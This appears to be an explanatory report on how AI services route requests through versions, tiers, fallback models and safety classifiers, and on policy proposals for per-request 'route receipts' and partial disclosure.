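# Transparency for AI services without full disclosure: what to record, what may stay secret, and how to check

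## What happens between a request and an answer

Transparency for AI services concerns what the companies that run chatbots and similar systems tell others about how those systems produce answers. An AI service is a model together with the instructions, routing, safety systems, tools and servers used to handle a request. The provider is the company that runs the service. A customer is a business or public body that builds on the service or uses it in its own work, often through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). The user is whoever reads the answer.

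People usually say that "the model" answered or got something wrong. The independent researcher Vincent Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, argues that this wording dates from when a product was a single named model. Services now choose a version, a speed, a set of tools and sometimes a different model, and any of these choices can change the answer without changing the label. A request's route is the path it takes through the service.

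A tenant who wants to know whether her lease lets her sublet a room might ask ChatGPT, or an app that a housing charity has built on a provider's API. Her question goes through much the same steps either way, but the charity can see a good deal that she can't.

### From a name to a version

In ChatGPT the tenant picks a name from a menu or accepts the default. In December 2026 one of the names is "Latest". At most thinking levels it means GPT-6.2 for people whose menu includes that model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The name "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol at the ordinary thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the level called Pro. People on the free plan get a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna. This is all on a public help page, but the tenant can't tell from the name alone. The model can also change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on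 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The charity's software also sends a model name. This can be a moving alias, which points to whatever version is current, or a pinned version, which always points to the same one. OpenAI calls pinned versions snapshots and explains on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that their purpose is to keep performance and behaviour consistent.

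Until 13 January 2026, software that requested OpenAI's small voice model as `gpt-realtime-mini` got the version dated 6 October 2025. That day, OpenAI pointed the name to the version dated 15 December 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Customers who used the short name got the new model without changing their code, while those who had specified `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06` kept the old one.

Aliases give customers improvements without any work on their side, but nobody who repeats last month's test can be sure of testing the same model. Some aliases change often. OpenAI released or updated `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT, six times between 5 May and 24 November 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. Google promises two weeks' notice by e-mail before it changes the version behind one of its "latest" names. It promises only that its "stable" names "usually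 don't change".

The format of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. *Model IDs and versioning* explains that among Anthropic's Claude models, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

Pinning also leaves parts of the service free to change. It fixes the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that the model computes with. Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind a model ID. It may still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that selects each next piece of text from the model's probabilities), and it tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how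 GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, but the model names stayed the same. Customers knew about the fix because OpenAI announced it and advised those who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

### Instructions, capacity and effort

Before the tenant's question reaches the model, the provider adds its own text in front of it. This text, the system prompt, gives the model current information and guides how it responds. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt its chat apps use for each current model. That version applies in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so a user who reads the public text can't be sure that it applied to her own conversation. Changes to these prompts don't affect the API, where the customer writes the instructions. The tenant would normally see the charity's instructions only if the charity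 showed them to her. A new system prompt can noticeably change a product. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and kept the same model name.

The provider then assigns the request a capacity tier, which determines how quickly it is processed. OpenAI's Fast mode tier runs at up to two and a half times the standard speed. If a customer's traffic climbs too steeply, OpenAI may serve some of the Fast requests at standard speed and charge the standard price. OpenAI's *Fast mode* suggests that customers sending more than a million input tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one) increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, though the exact cut-off varies with the model and the traffic. The tenant would notice only a slower answer after a downgrade. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, a field in the downgraded response reads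 "default", which the charity can check later if its software saved the response.

Reasoning effort is a separate setting for how much work the model puts into a reply. For Claude, Anthropic explains, it controls how many tokens the model spends, and a default applies when a request leaves the setting blank. Changing that default changes every request that relies on it. What a named setting does can also change. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, having observed that users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February, so for 25 days people who had chosen Extended got less thinking than the setting had given before. OpenAI disclosed this in a note dated 4 February, so users could learn of the changes afterwards, but only the provider could have seen them on the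 day they happened.

### Tools, safety checks and fallback

The model may now search the web or look through files. In OpenAI's API, once the customer has enabled web search, the model decides from the question whether to use it. If it searches, the response includes an entry for the search and links to the sources, as Schmalbach notes in his survey of providers' documentation. The tenant can check an answer against its sources, though the answer may differ next week because the pages have changed. If the service instead pulls passages from her uploaded lease and misses the clause on subletting, the answer will be wrong even though the model correctly used the passages it received. She will see the links in a searched answer, but she can't tell which passages the model received unless the charity's app displays them.

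Safety classifiers are separate programs that flag requests or answers as dangerous or forbidden. They will rarely flag a question about a lease, but they easily might flag a security engineer's question about malware. A harmless request that a classifier flags is called a false positive. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier flags a request or answer, the customer receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category, such as cyber or biological harm, and a short explanation. The customer can learn from the category, when one is given, which kind of rule applied, but the response contains no score or threshold to show how close the request came to passing. Classifiers are also among the parts that Anthropic may change without changing a model's ID, so a request that went through in March could fail in June.

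Fallback means handing a request to another model when the first refuses, fails or is full. With most of the Claude models that have these classifiers, a customer can switch on a form of fallback in which the second model answers within the same call. The response then includes the name of the model that served it and a marker at the point of the handoff. Anthropic does not publish each model's table of which model takes over for which category. For about an hour after a handoff, the service can send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model. Those responses have no handoff marker because no model declined on that turn, so the customer has to work out what happened from the model name and the usage figures.

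In ChatGPT, fallback more often results from usage limits. When a user reaches a thinking limit, the service may continue "with another available model", in OpenAI's words. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but left it out of the menu, so those users could get answers from a model they couldn't select.

### Where the model runs

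Each request also runs in a particular region. By default, Anthropic uses any region with available capacity. A customer can require the United States instead, for 1.1 times the usual price, and a field in the response shows where the model ran, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. In Anthropic's enterprise product, only the account's owners and staff with a particular privacy permission can see the region setting, according to Anthropic. The region has little effect on the wording of an answer, but it can affect whether the answer is acceptable, because a lease contains personal data and the charity may have promised to keep such data in one country.

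Below the region is the hardware, which the customer cannot see. Anthropic runs the same Claude models on several makes of chip. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate infrastructure bugs degraded the models' answers in August and September 2025. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another was a misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips, which corrupted some output from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 over four days. The model names did not change and the symptoms varied between machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

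Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. For about six weeks users complained that it had got worse, but they described different problems. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (InfoQ, 2026) links the complaints to three unrelated changes, which LeadDev dates to 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. In the first, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the screen seemed to freeze during long periods of thinking. In the second, a bug began discarding the model's earlier reasoning in the middle of a session. In the third, a new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool uses. The model's weights did not change during this period. Anthropic later wrote that the changes had affected different slices of traffic at different times, which looked from outside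 like one broad decline, and that its own staff and tests could not reproduce the problems at first.

The provider had access to everything and still needed weeks to find the causes. A note on each answer giving the effort level and the version of the instructions would probably have exposed two of the three causes much sooner. It might well have missed the third, the bug of 26 March, because it would have contained only what somebody had thought to log.

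### Model cards and system cards

Providers publish model cards and system cards. A model card describes the purpose, evaluation results, limitations and known risks of a trained model or family of models. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Both help a customer decide whether to use a model at all.

System cards are much less useful to someone with a complaint about one answer, partly because of timing. The card Anthropic wrote for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 could not have included an instruction that the company added to Claude Code on 16 April. A card can also cover more than one product. When OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 system card for safety details, on the grounds that the underlying model was the same.

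Even if the card were revised every morning, the charity could learn from it that fallback exists and when it applies, but not whether fallback occurred for the tenant's question at three o'clock on a Tuesday. That requires someone to record the route while the request is running or soon after.

### Between a product name and full publication

At one extreme, the user sees only a product name. If the tenant gets a wrong answer, the cause might be a new version, a missed clause, a lower effort setting or a substitute model, and she can't tell which.

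At the other extreme, the provider publishes everything, including its weights, code, instructions, logs and the thresholds at which its classifiers act. Schmalbach thinks a demand for all this "will fail", because providers have legitimate reasons to protect safety systems, security-sensitive logic and their optimisation methods. Publishing the logs would also expose other people's requests.

Publishing the model would not answer the tenant's question, because a user can have the complete weights and still not know how a service handled her request. OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 for others to run. Anyone who runs one for the public becomes a provider, with their own versions and settings. Schmalbach found that two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, give the operator logs and performance figures but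 by default produce no record that accompanies an answer.

Schmalbach's proposal lies between the extremes. He suggests a "route receipt", a short record of the route that served one request. It should include the consequential facts, meaning facts about how the service produced an answer that change whether someone can trust, reproduce, govern or challenge that answer. A fact can be consequential for one reader but not for another. The tenant may only need to know that the service used a different model, while the charity needs the exact version and the region, and the provider's engineers need to know which machines were involved. The question is which facts a service should record about each request, and which of them each reader should be able to see.

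## Deciding how much to ask for

Anyone who wants such a record first has to decide whether a partial one is enough. Schmalbach expects a demand for everything to fail, but thinks it is practical to demand the consequential facts. He compares the record to a shop receipt, which shows what a customer bought, when and at what price, but not the shop's supply chain or staff schedule.

Here he doesn't separate the claim that nobody will get full disclosure from the claim that nobody needs it. The two rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

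### Whether anyone could get everything, and whether anyone needs it

The claim that nobody will get full disclosure is a prediction that providers will act on their reasons for secrecy. Schmalbach doesn't describe a case in which somebody asked for full disclosure and didn't get it. The prediction is plausible, but it is a weak argument for asking for less, because providers also fight modest demands. In 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, went to court to block a California law that requires only a high-level summary of training data.

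The claim that nobody needs full disclosure is based on an invented example and a survey. In the example, a customer of Northstar, a legal-software company, complains that an AI summary of a contract missed an exception. Northstar's engineers don't need to see the provider's routing code to investigate. With a record of how the request was routed, they can rule out a substitute model and a capacity downgrade, and they find that the model name now points to a newer version than the one they tested.

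Schmalbach surveyed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs as of 29 April 2026. All eight made some of the relevant facts available, but none combined them in one record for each answer. Because he included only platforms that documented at least one such fact, the survey supports the view that a record is feasible but is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. He calls the work a position paper and notes that it contains no measurements from live services.

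The case for partial disclosure depends mostly on the claim about need. If a person needs a system's full workings to find out whether it treats her fairly, and the provider won't release them, a partial record isn't enough, and it might be sensible not to use the system. What someone needs also depends on the question. Northstar's engineers wanted to know why one answer was wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a service gives worse answers to people who write in Polish can't learn that from the receipt for her own request.

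### Restricting the readers or restricting the contents

Legal scholars were arguing about partial disclosure well before chatbots became common, mostly in connection with credit scores and tax audits. The American law professor Frank Pasquale used the term "qualified transparency" for letting only selected people examine secret material, under conditions. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, quote two proposals that Pasquale made with Danielle Citron in 2014. One would give the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, access to credit-scoring systems and have it audit most of them twice a year. The other would let a court order confidentiality in an individual case while independent experts reviewed the code. Pasquale's proposals owed little to respect for trade secrets, since in *The Black Box Society* (2015) he saw little evidence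 that losing secrecy would reduce innovation.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that publishing source code is often unnecessary, because computer science offers other ways to check a system, and often insufficient, because code is hard to analyse. In one of the alternatives it describes, an agency fixes its decision rule in advance with a cryptographic code that hides the rule, and can later prove that it applied that same rule. The paper also warns that publication can do harm, for example by helping tax cheats avoid an audit. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) quotes this argument at length and disputes it.

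The idea entered international policy when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, called in its AI principles for meaningful information "appropriate to the context". Schmalbach takes the phrase to mean that different readers should get different amounts of detail. But the phrase doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate. Busuioc and colleagues objected to similar wording in the EU's draft AI Act, which called for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" from providers of high-risk systems. They argued that most providers would assess their own compliance and so would in effect set the standard.

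Citron and Pasquale would let an auditor look inside the scoring system. Schmalbach would give an auditor the fullest version of the record, along with the reasons for withholding anything from other readers, but the record never contains the formulas the service uses to choose a route. An auditor who wanted those formulas would need some other right of access.

### A longer public list and a shorter one

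In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would, among other things, have made AI developers more open about safety. The same month, he asked three senior academics and policy experts to advise the state. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The group treats transparency as a means to accountability and thinks it often falls short without independent checks. Under its "trust but verify" approach, developers would publish information about their models, and the state would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test what the developers publish.

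Bommasani and colleagues start from how little developers were publishing. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers on the information they made public. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of a model once people use it. The researchers want more openness about all three, and also about security and testing before release.

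They also argue from history. Energy companies did not fully share what they knew about climate change with the public or policymakers, and independent assessment might have led to better decisions. The comparison with AI developers is reasonable, because they know far more about their models than anyone outside does. Their comparison with seat belts is less useful here. Carmakers opposed them, the US government required them in new cars from 1968, and cars remained useful to the people who bought them. But a seat belt doesn't reveal anything to a competitor, so the example can't show that compulsory disclosure is harmless.

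Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge arguments against transparency, including security and competition. In response, they generally recommend designing each disclosure for a purpose and choosing its audience. They often favour disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harm first. Where publication would be unwise, a government agency or a certified auditor could receive the information instead. They also want California to align its rules with existing rules elsewhere, to limit the work for companies that operate in several places.

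A much shorter list comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm. It invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in keeping their legal duties light. Writing for the firm, Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, proposes a fact sheet with entries such as these:

- the date at which the model's training data ends
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
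- links to the terms of service
- scores on well-established benchmarks

Only developers of base models would have to publish it. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model would at most have to give facts it knows first-hand, such as its own location.

Perault mainly argues that disclosure laws make it harder for start-ups to compete with large companies. These laws punish mistakes, so companies spend money to avoid them. Large companies can give the work to lawyers and policy staff they already employ, while a start-up may not even have a general counsel. The gap would widen if each US state had different requirements. This is plausible, though Perault doesn't estimate what compliance costs companies of any size.

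Perault also makes a constitutional argument. American courts are most willing to accept compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court has ruled against two California disclosure laws. One required companies to assess the risks their services posed to children, and the other required social media companies to report on their content moderation. Perault concludes that a law requiring developers to speculate about future risks would probably fail too.

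That could be a problem for parts of the California list. It is much less of one for a route record, because whether a substitute model answered a question at three o'clock is a matter of fact. The objection about burden still applies, and Schmalbach concedes it is real. Somebody has to build the logging system, control who can read the logs and decide how long to keep them.

The short list also leaves out most of what can go wrong with a running service. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026, five of the six entries would have stayed the same, and the sixth, the benchmark scores, would have changed only if someone had rerun the tests at the new setting. The fact sheet could help people choose a model, as Perault intends, but it could not show them how the service handled a particular question.

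### When the provider writes the account

Busuioc and colleagues think that much of what people now call transparency is what they term communication rather than disclosure. Disclosure means that outsiders see the original material, such as documents, data or code. In communication, the holder of a secret describes what it is keeping hidden, and chooses what to mention and how to present it. They give the European Central Bank as an earlier example. Under pressure to release more, the bank argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and it resisted giving access to the raw material.

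Busuioc and colleagues argue that explanations have taken the place of disclosure in AI. A common technique is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the original and is used to explain its decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom they quote, points out that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. The two must therefore differ somewhere, and whoever builds the explanation has much choice about where. Different techniques can pick out different factors as decisive for the same decision. Busuioc and colleagues also cite research in which a model's owner could adjust the explanation to hide bias from an auditor. Once regulators accept explanations of this kind, providers have less reason to open the system, and secrecy becomes the norm.

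Their main example of the damage is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families went bankrupt, and the state took thousands of children into care. People who tried to challenge the system learned that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. Separately, the Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions to the supplier.

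This criticism only partly applies to a route receipt, which the service logs for a particular request. Busuioc and colleagues value raw, detailed records because they are harder to spin. However, the provider would still run the computers that write the receipt, and it would have much influence over which fields to include or blank out. A customer who reads that no fallback occurred would have to trust the provider.

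The remedies Busuioc and colleagues propose are hard to apply to chatbots. They want public authorities to buy only from suppliers who give up their secrecy rights, and to prefer models simple enough for a person to read. Where an opaque model is unavoidable, they suggest publishing its source code. This could work for a system that calculates a risk score from a modest number of inputs. They quote Rudin's finding that there is no evidence that transparent models are less accurate in criminal justice, but nobody has built a readable model that can do the work of a large language model. They accept that seeing inside a system doesn't always mean understanding it, but argue that journalists, academics and regulators can study disclosed material on everyone else's behalf.

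### What happened to a modest demand

AB 2013, the California law that xAI challenged, is a useful test of the middle course, although it covers training data and not individual answers. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, use the law to illustrate three fallacies about disclosure. They do not oppose transparency; five of the ten also worked on the California report.

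In one fallacy, called the specification gap, the information a law requires can't achieve the law's purpose. The gap appears when you match common aims with the least information that would serve them. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model's training data included her name and likeness has to be able to search that data, but AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require only descriptions of it.

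AB 2013 came to require less detail as it went through the legislature. After critics objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the number of data points. OpenAI then posted a short document in general terms. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

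The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is true. People often propose "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well nutrition labels on food work in the United States. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

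AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Enforcement would probably rely on a general consumer law with a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of some of its transparency rules. Admitting to training on copyrighted books also makes a copyright lawsuit more likely, so a developer may find it cheaper to say little.

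Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. American home buyers face some 50 federal disclosure forms, so many that the risks are hard to understand. Information is also of limited use to people who have no alternative. If every model that is good at writing news was trained on copyrighted articles, a buyer who objects has no other model to choose. Companies can also respond in ways nobody intended. After sesame became an allergen that US food labels had to disclose, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little.

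xAI's complaint against AB 2013 overlaps with this criticism. The company argued that the law gives competitors a "roadmap" to its methods, and also that it fails to make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues note that the second point resembles their own specification gap, though they would fix it by making the requirements fit their purpose.

A route record should do better than AB 2013 in some ways. A provider can't fill the model version field with generalities, because a missing version would be obvious. A business customer that learns of an unwanted fallback can often switch fallback off or pin a version. Most chatbot users can't do either, so the impact gap may be as wide for them as for home buyers. A route record doesn't narrow the enforcement gap for anyone, because a false entry looks the same as a true one.

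### Who should have to justify secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg ask who should decide how much to disclose. They argue that organisations making important decisions about people, for example about jobs or credit, pose what economists call a principal-agent problem, because they act on the public's behalf but have interests of their own and know more about what they are doing. Such an organisation may choose a cheap, inaccurate system because the system's errors mostly harm other people. It then has a reason to keep the system secret, since disclosure would expose the choice. Amazon's tool for screening job applicants shows how the problem can start. The company trained it on past hiring data, and it turned out to disadvantage women.

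An organisation may be right that disclosure would help cheats or competitors, but one with something to hide would make the same claim. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that nobody should accept such claims at face value and that the organisation should not have the final say.

They don't ask for everything to be public either, but would start with figures they think no organisation has a legitimate reason to hide. These are the distribution of decisions across social groups and an "error profile", which shows how often the system wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people, overall and in each group. If the figures show marked disparities, the organisation would have to justify them or disclose more, perhaps to an auditor or a court. They would usually require extensive disclosure for a very low-quality system, because they don't find worries about cheating or losing trade secrets convincing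 in that case.

One objection is that organisations often don't know their error rates. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Cofone and Strandburg answer that the distribution of decisions is still observable, and that it is concerning if an organisation can't estimate its errors at all. They would make the estimate a condition of using the system.

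Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often organisations use secrecy as a cover. Error rates are easier to define for a yes-or-no decision than for a paragraph of advice. They say that developers of generative systems should report equivalent measures, but don't say what those would be for an ordinary chatbot conversation. Safety classifiers are easier to report on, because a provider could publish the share of harmless requests they flag, broken down by language, without revealing the threshold.

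Their scheme is a form of partial disclosure. Unlike Schmalbach's, it requires more disclosure when there are signs of trouble and makes the organisation justify withholding more. His redaction notices would also require a reason for each omission, but he doesn't say who could reject the reason.

### What each position would ask of one chatbot

Suppose a city-owned electricity company runs a customer-service chatbot built on a provider's API. The chatbot answers questions about tariffs and can grant or refuse payment plans. It wrongly tells a customer that she can leave her contract without a fee, and the next day it refuses her a payment plan. None of these authors discusses such a chatbot, so the table applies their general arguments to it.

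| Position | What it would require | What the customer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Perault | The developer of the base model posts a short fact sheet. | The model's training data may be older than the current tariff. |
| Bommasani and colleagues | The developer publishes its data, safety, security and testing practices, and outsiders can check them. A public system collects reports of harm. | How the developer tested the model, and where to report the wrong advice. |
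| Schmalbach | The service keeps a record of each answer, with simple labels for her and more detail for the electricity company. | Whether a substitute model gave the wrong advice. |
| Shen and colleagues | Legislators choose a clear purpose and a standard format, and give an agency the means to check what companies file. | Whatever the chosen purpose calls for, with a better chance that it is true. |
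| Cofone and Strandburg | The electricity company publishes error rates and outcomes for payment plans by social group, and discloses more if they look skewed. | Whether the chatbot wrongly refuses people like her more often than others. |
| Busuioc and colleagues | The electricity company discloses how the system works to those it affects, and its contract makes the provider give up secrecy. | How the chatbot decides on payment plans, perhaps with a journalist's or an expert's help. |

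Most of these demands are compatible, because they fall on different organisations and deal with different problems. Schmalbach's record would help trace the bad advice about the fee, but it would hardly help her show that the refusal was unfair. She would need the error rates or access to the decision system to show that.

The sources would disagree most if the provider refused to open the part that decides on payment plans. Schmalbach would accept a record that marks the omission and gives a reason. Busuioc and colleagues would want the electricity company, as a public body, to consider seriously whether to use the chatbot for those decisions at all.

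## Choosing the facts and writing the record

A provider's engineers need a list of fields and the values each field can take, because an instruction to "be transparent" is too vague to implement. Schmalbach chooses fields that record consequential facts, which he defines as facts that change someone's ability to trust, reproduce, govern or challenge the answer.

The four verbs cover different needs. Sources help a reader decide whether to trust an answer, and an exact version lets a researcher reproduce an experiment. A customer needs to know the region to govern where its data goes, and someone who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know that a safety system caused it. A fact can therefore pass the test even if it did not affect the answer.

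### Twelve facts a service could record

The table applies the test to twelve facts that a service could log about one request. Schmalbach's record can include the first eight but excludes the last four.

| Fact | Does it pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved version (the exact model behind the name) | Yes | Nobody can repeat a test or trace a change in behaviour without it. |
| Capacity tier | Yes, for whoever pays | It affects the speed and the bill. |
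| Reasoning effort | Yes | The same model can give a worse answer when it does less work. |
| Tools used | Yes | A searched answer depends on web pages, and an answer from files depends on the passages retrieved. |
| Truncated input | Yes | A model can't summarise a clause that the service cut off. |
| Fallback | Yes | A weaker model may have answered. |
| Safety action | Yes | Without it, a blocked or altered answer can look like a mistake by the model. |
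| Region | Yes, where a law or contract restricts it | A correct answer may still be unacceptable. |
| Router score | Rarely | The customer needs to know which model the router chose, and the number behind the choice adds little. |
| Classifier threshold | Sometimes | It could help a user contest a refusal, but it could also help an attacker stay just below it. |
| Server name | Sometimes | It is irrelevant until one group of machines develops a fault. |
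| Reasoning text | Sometimes | It could show where an answer went wrong. |

Thresholds, server names and reasoning text can all pass the test, but Schmalbach leaves them out because of a separate boundary. It excludes hidden reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it answers), proprietary routing logic, safety details that would help someone get around a safeguard, and maps of the infrastructure. The boundary takes priority over the test, so he would withhold the reasoning text even when it influenced the answer.

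A less detailed fact is often enough. The record can show that the service fell back to another provider because the first had reached a rate limit, without giving the limit. It can give the location as "global" for a request that could have run in any region.

Truncation is the easiest of the eight to overlook. Microsoft sells a router that picks a model for each prompt, and warns that the smallest model in the pool limits how much text the service can handle. A long contract could fit one model but be too long for another, and the customer would see the same product name both times.

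### What the schema requires

Schmalbach turns the list into a schema, a template that software can use to check whether a record is complete and well formed. Version 0.1 has ten required fields. Five are for bookkeeping: the schema's version number, an ID for the receipt, an ID for the request, the time, and a list of redactions. The other five describe the route:

- `model_identifier_type`: whether the name in the request was fixed, a moving alias or a router
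- `fallback`: whether fallback occurred, with optional details of the reason and the models involved
- `safety`: whether a safety system intervened, with an optional category and visible effect, such as masking or refusal
- `region_class`: the kind of location, such as a region the customer selected or a global pool
- `completion_status`: whether the answer was complete, hit a length limit or stopped because of an error or a safety block

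The optional fields record the requested and resolved model, the capacity tier, the effort level, the tools, the amount of retrieved text, any truncation, the chain of providers and the class of retention period. A provider can add its own facts, but only in the `provider_extensions` field. The schema rejects unfamiliar fields anywhere else so that the standard fields keep the same meaning across services.

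A service has to fill in `fallback` and `safety` even when nothing happened. If it recorded fallback only when fallback occurred, a blank could mean that the original model had answered or that nobody had logged the event. The schema therefore has four values for fallback: "none", "occurred", "unknown" and "redacted". An engineer investigating a bad answer may find "none" the most useful value, because it rules out fallback as the cause.

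The schema has weaknesses that would matter to anyone who copied it into a contract. The most serious is that `resolved_model` is optional, so a valid receipt can state that the model name was a moving alias but omit which version it pointed to.

All five required route fields also accept "unknown", so a receipt with two ID numbers, a time and five unknowns would pass the automatic check. Providers sometimes don't know the value, and removing the option would encourage them to guess. A customer could instead require the resolved version and limit how often the provider may answer "unknown".

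The meaning of "fallback" is also imprecise. In one of Schmalbach's examples, the receipt records a fallback when a request moves from priority to standard capacity, though nothing suggests that a different model answered. An administrator who counted fallbacks from such records would group slow answers with answers from substitute models.

### Northstar's missing exception

The fictional company Northstar shows how the record should work. Northstar tested its contract summaries with a model alias, `contract-pro-latest`, and was satisfied with the results. It paid for priority capacity, let the model search uploaded contracts, switched off web search and allowed fallback. After two months without problems, a customer complained about a memo that described an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) as unconditional, even though the contract contained an exception.

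Northstar's engineers saw many possible causes. Their prompt could have been badly worded. The file search could have missed the clause or returned a policy document instead of the contract. A different model could have answered, perhaps one with room for less text. The model could have run out of space before it reached the exceptions, or the customer could have uploaded a damaged file. The fault could also have existed from the start without anyone noticing.

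This is part of the record for the request:

```
"requested_model": "contract-pro-latest",
"resolved_model": "contract-pro-2026-04-18",
"completion_status": "complete",
"context": { "input_truncated": "false" },
"service_tier": { "effective": "priority" },
"fallback": { "status": "none" }
```

The fallback line shows that no substitute model was used, which rules out the theory about a smaller one. The request got the priority capacity that Northstar had paid for. The service didn't cut the input, and the model finished its answer, so neither hit a length limit. Another line shows that no safety system intervened.

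The full record also lists one file search, which returned four passages from the contract and two from policy documents. Somebody still had to open the passages to see whether the exception was among them. Schmalbach has the engineers check the passage numbered 41.

The remaining possibility was the version. Northstar had tested the version dated 2 March 2026, but the memo came from the one dated 18 April. In the story, the newer version condenses exceptions more heavily. Northstar could pin the older version, add a test for indemnity exceptions, or extract exceptions in a separate step.

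The engineers could spot the change only because they knew which version they had tested. A customer who hadn't kept that detail would have learned only a date. The difference in dates doesn't prove that the new version caused the omission. To find out whether it did, the engineers have to run the same passages through the old version, preferably several times because a model's output varies. They can do this only while the provider still offers the old version.

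Schmalbach's printed example omits all five bookkeeping fields, so it would fail his schema's check. The omission is harmless in an illustration, but in practice an engineer would need the time and the request ID to find one memo among thousands.

He also chose a cause that the record could show. If Northstar had changed its own prompt, no field in the receipt would have shown it, and the engineers might have blamed the new version. In a second invented complaint, about slow and inconsistent summaries, the records again show the cause. Some requests had moved to standard capacity at busy times, and others had gone to a smaller model. Northstar then turns fallback off for its regulated customers and keeps it for less important work.

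### What eight platforms already recorded

Schmalbach surveyed the documentation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer services and for three cloud platforms that offer models to businesses: Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. The survey also covered OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, and the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang. The table reflects the documentation as of 29 April 2026.

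| Platform | What it exposed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capacity tier, web searches, citations, data-residency settings | The version behind an alias, a broad record of fallback |
| Anthropic | Capacity tier, web searches and their results, citations, usage counts | A general record of the resolved version, the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Capacity tier, the model its prompt router selected | A trace of tool searches, the region of each request |
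| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Stable and "latest" names, thinking budget, routing settings, how global endpoints behave | A record of the route that served a request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices about model lifecycles, the router's modes | A record of the route for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Routing and fallback settings, the model that answered after a fallback, limits on data retention | A trace of tool searches, a single combined record |
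| vLLM | Settings and logs, for the operator | A record that travels with the answer |
| SGLang | Settings and performance figures, for the operator | A record that travels with the answer |

The middle column shows that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and OpenRouter returned at least one fact about the particular request. Its entries for Google and Microsoft mostly describe settings and general behaviour, so a customer can learn from them only what might have happened. The platforms reported the capacity tier most consistently, probably because it affects the bill. The resolved version, which settled the Northstar case, was much harder to get.

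A gap in the table means only that Schmalbach didn't find the fact in the pages he surveyed, and the platform may still record it elsewhere.

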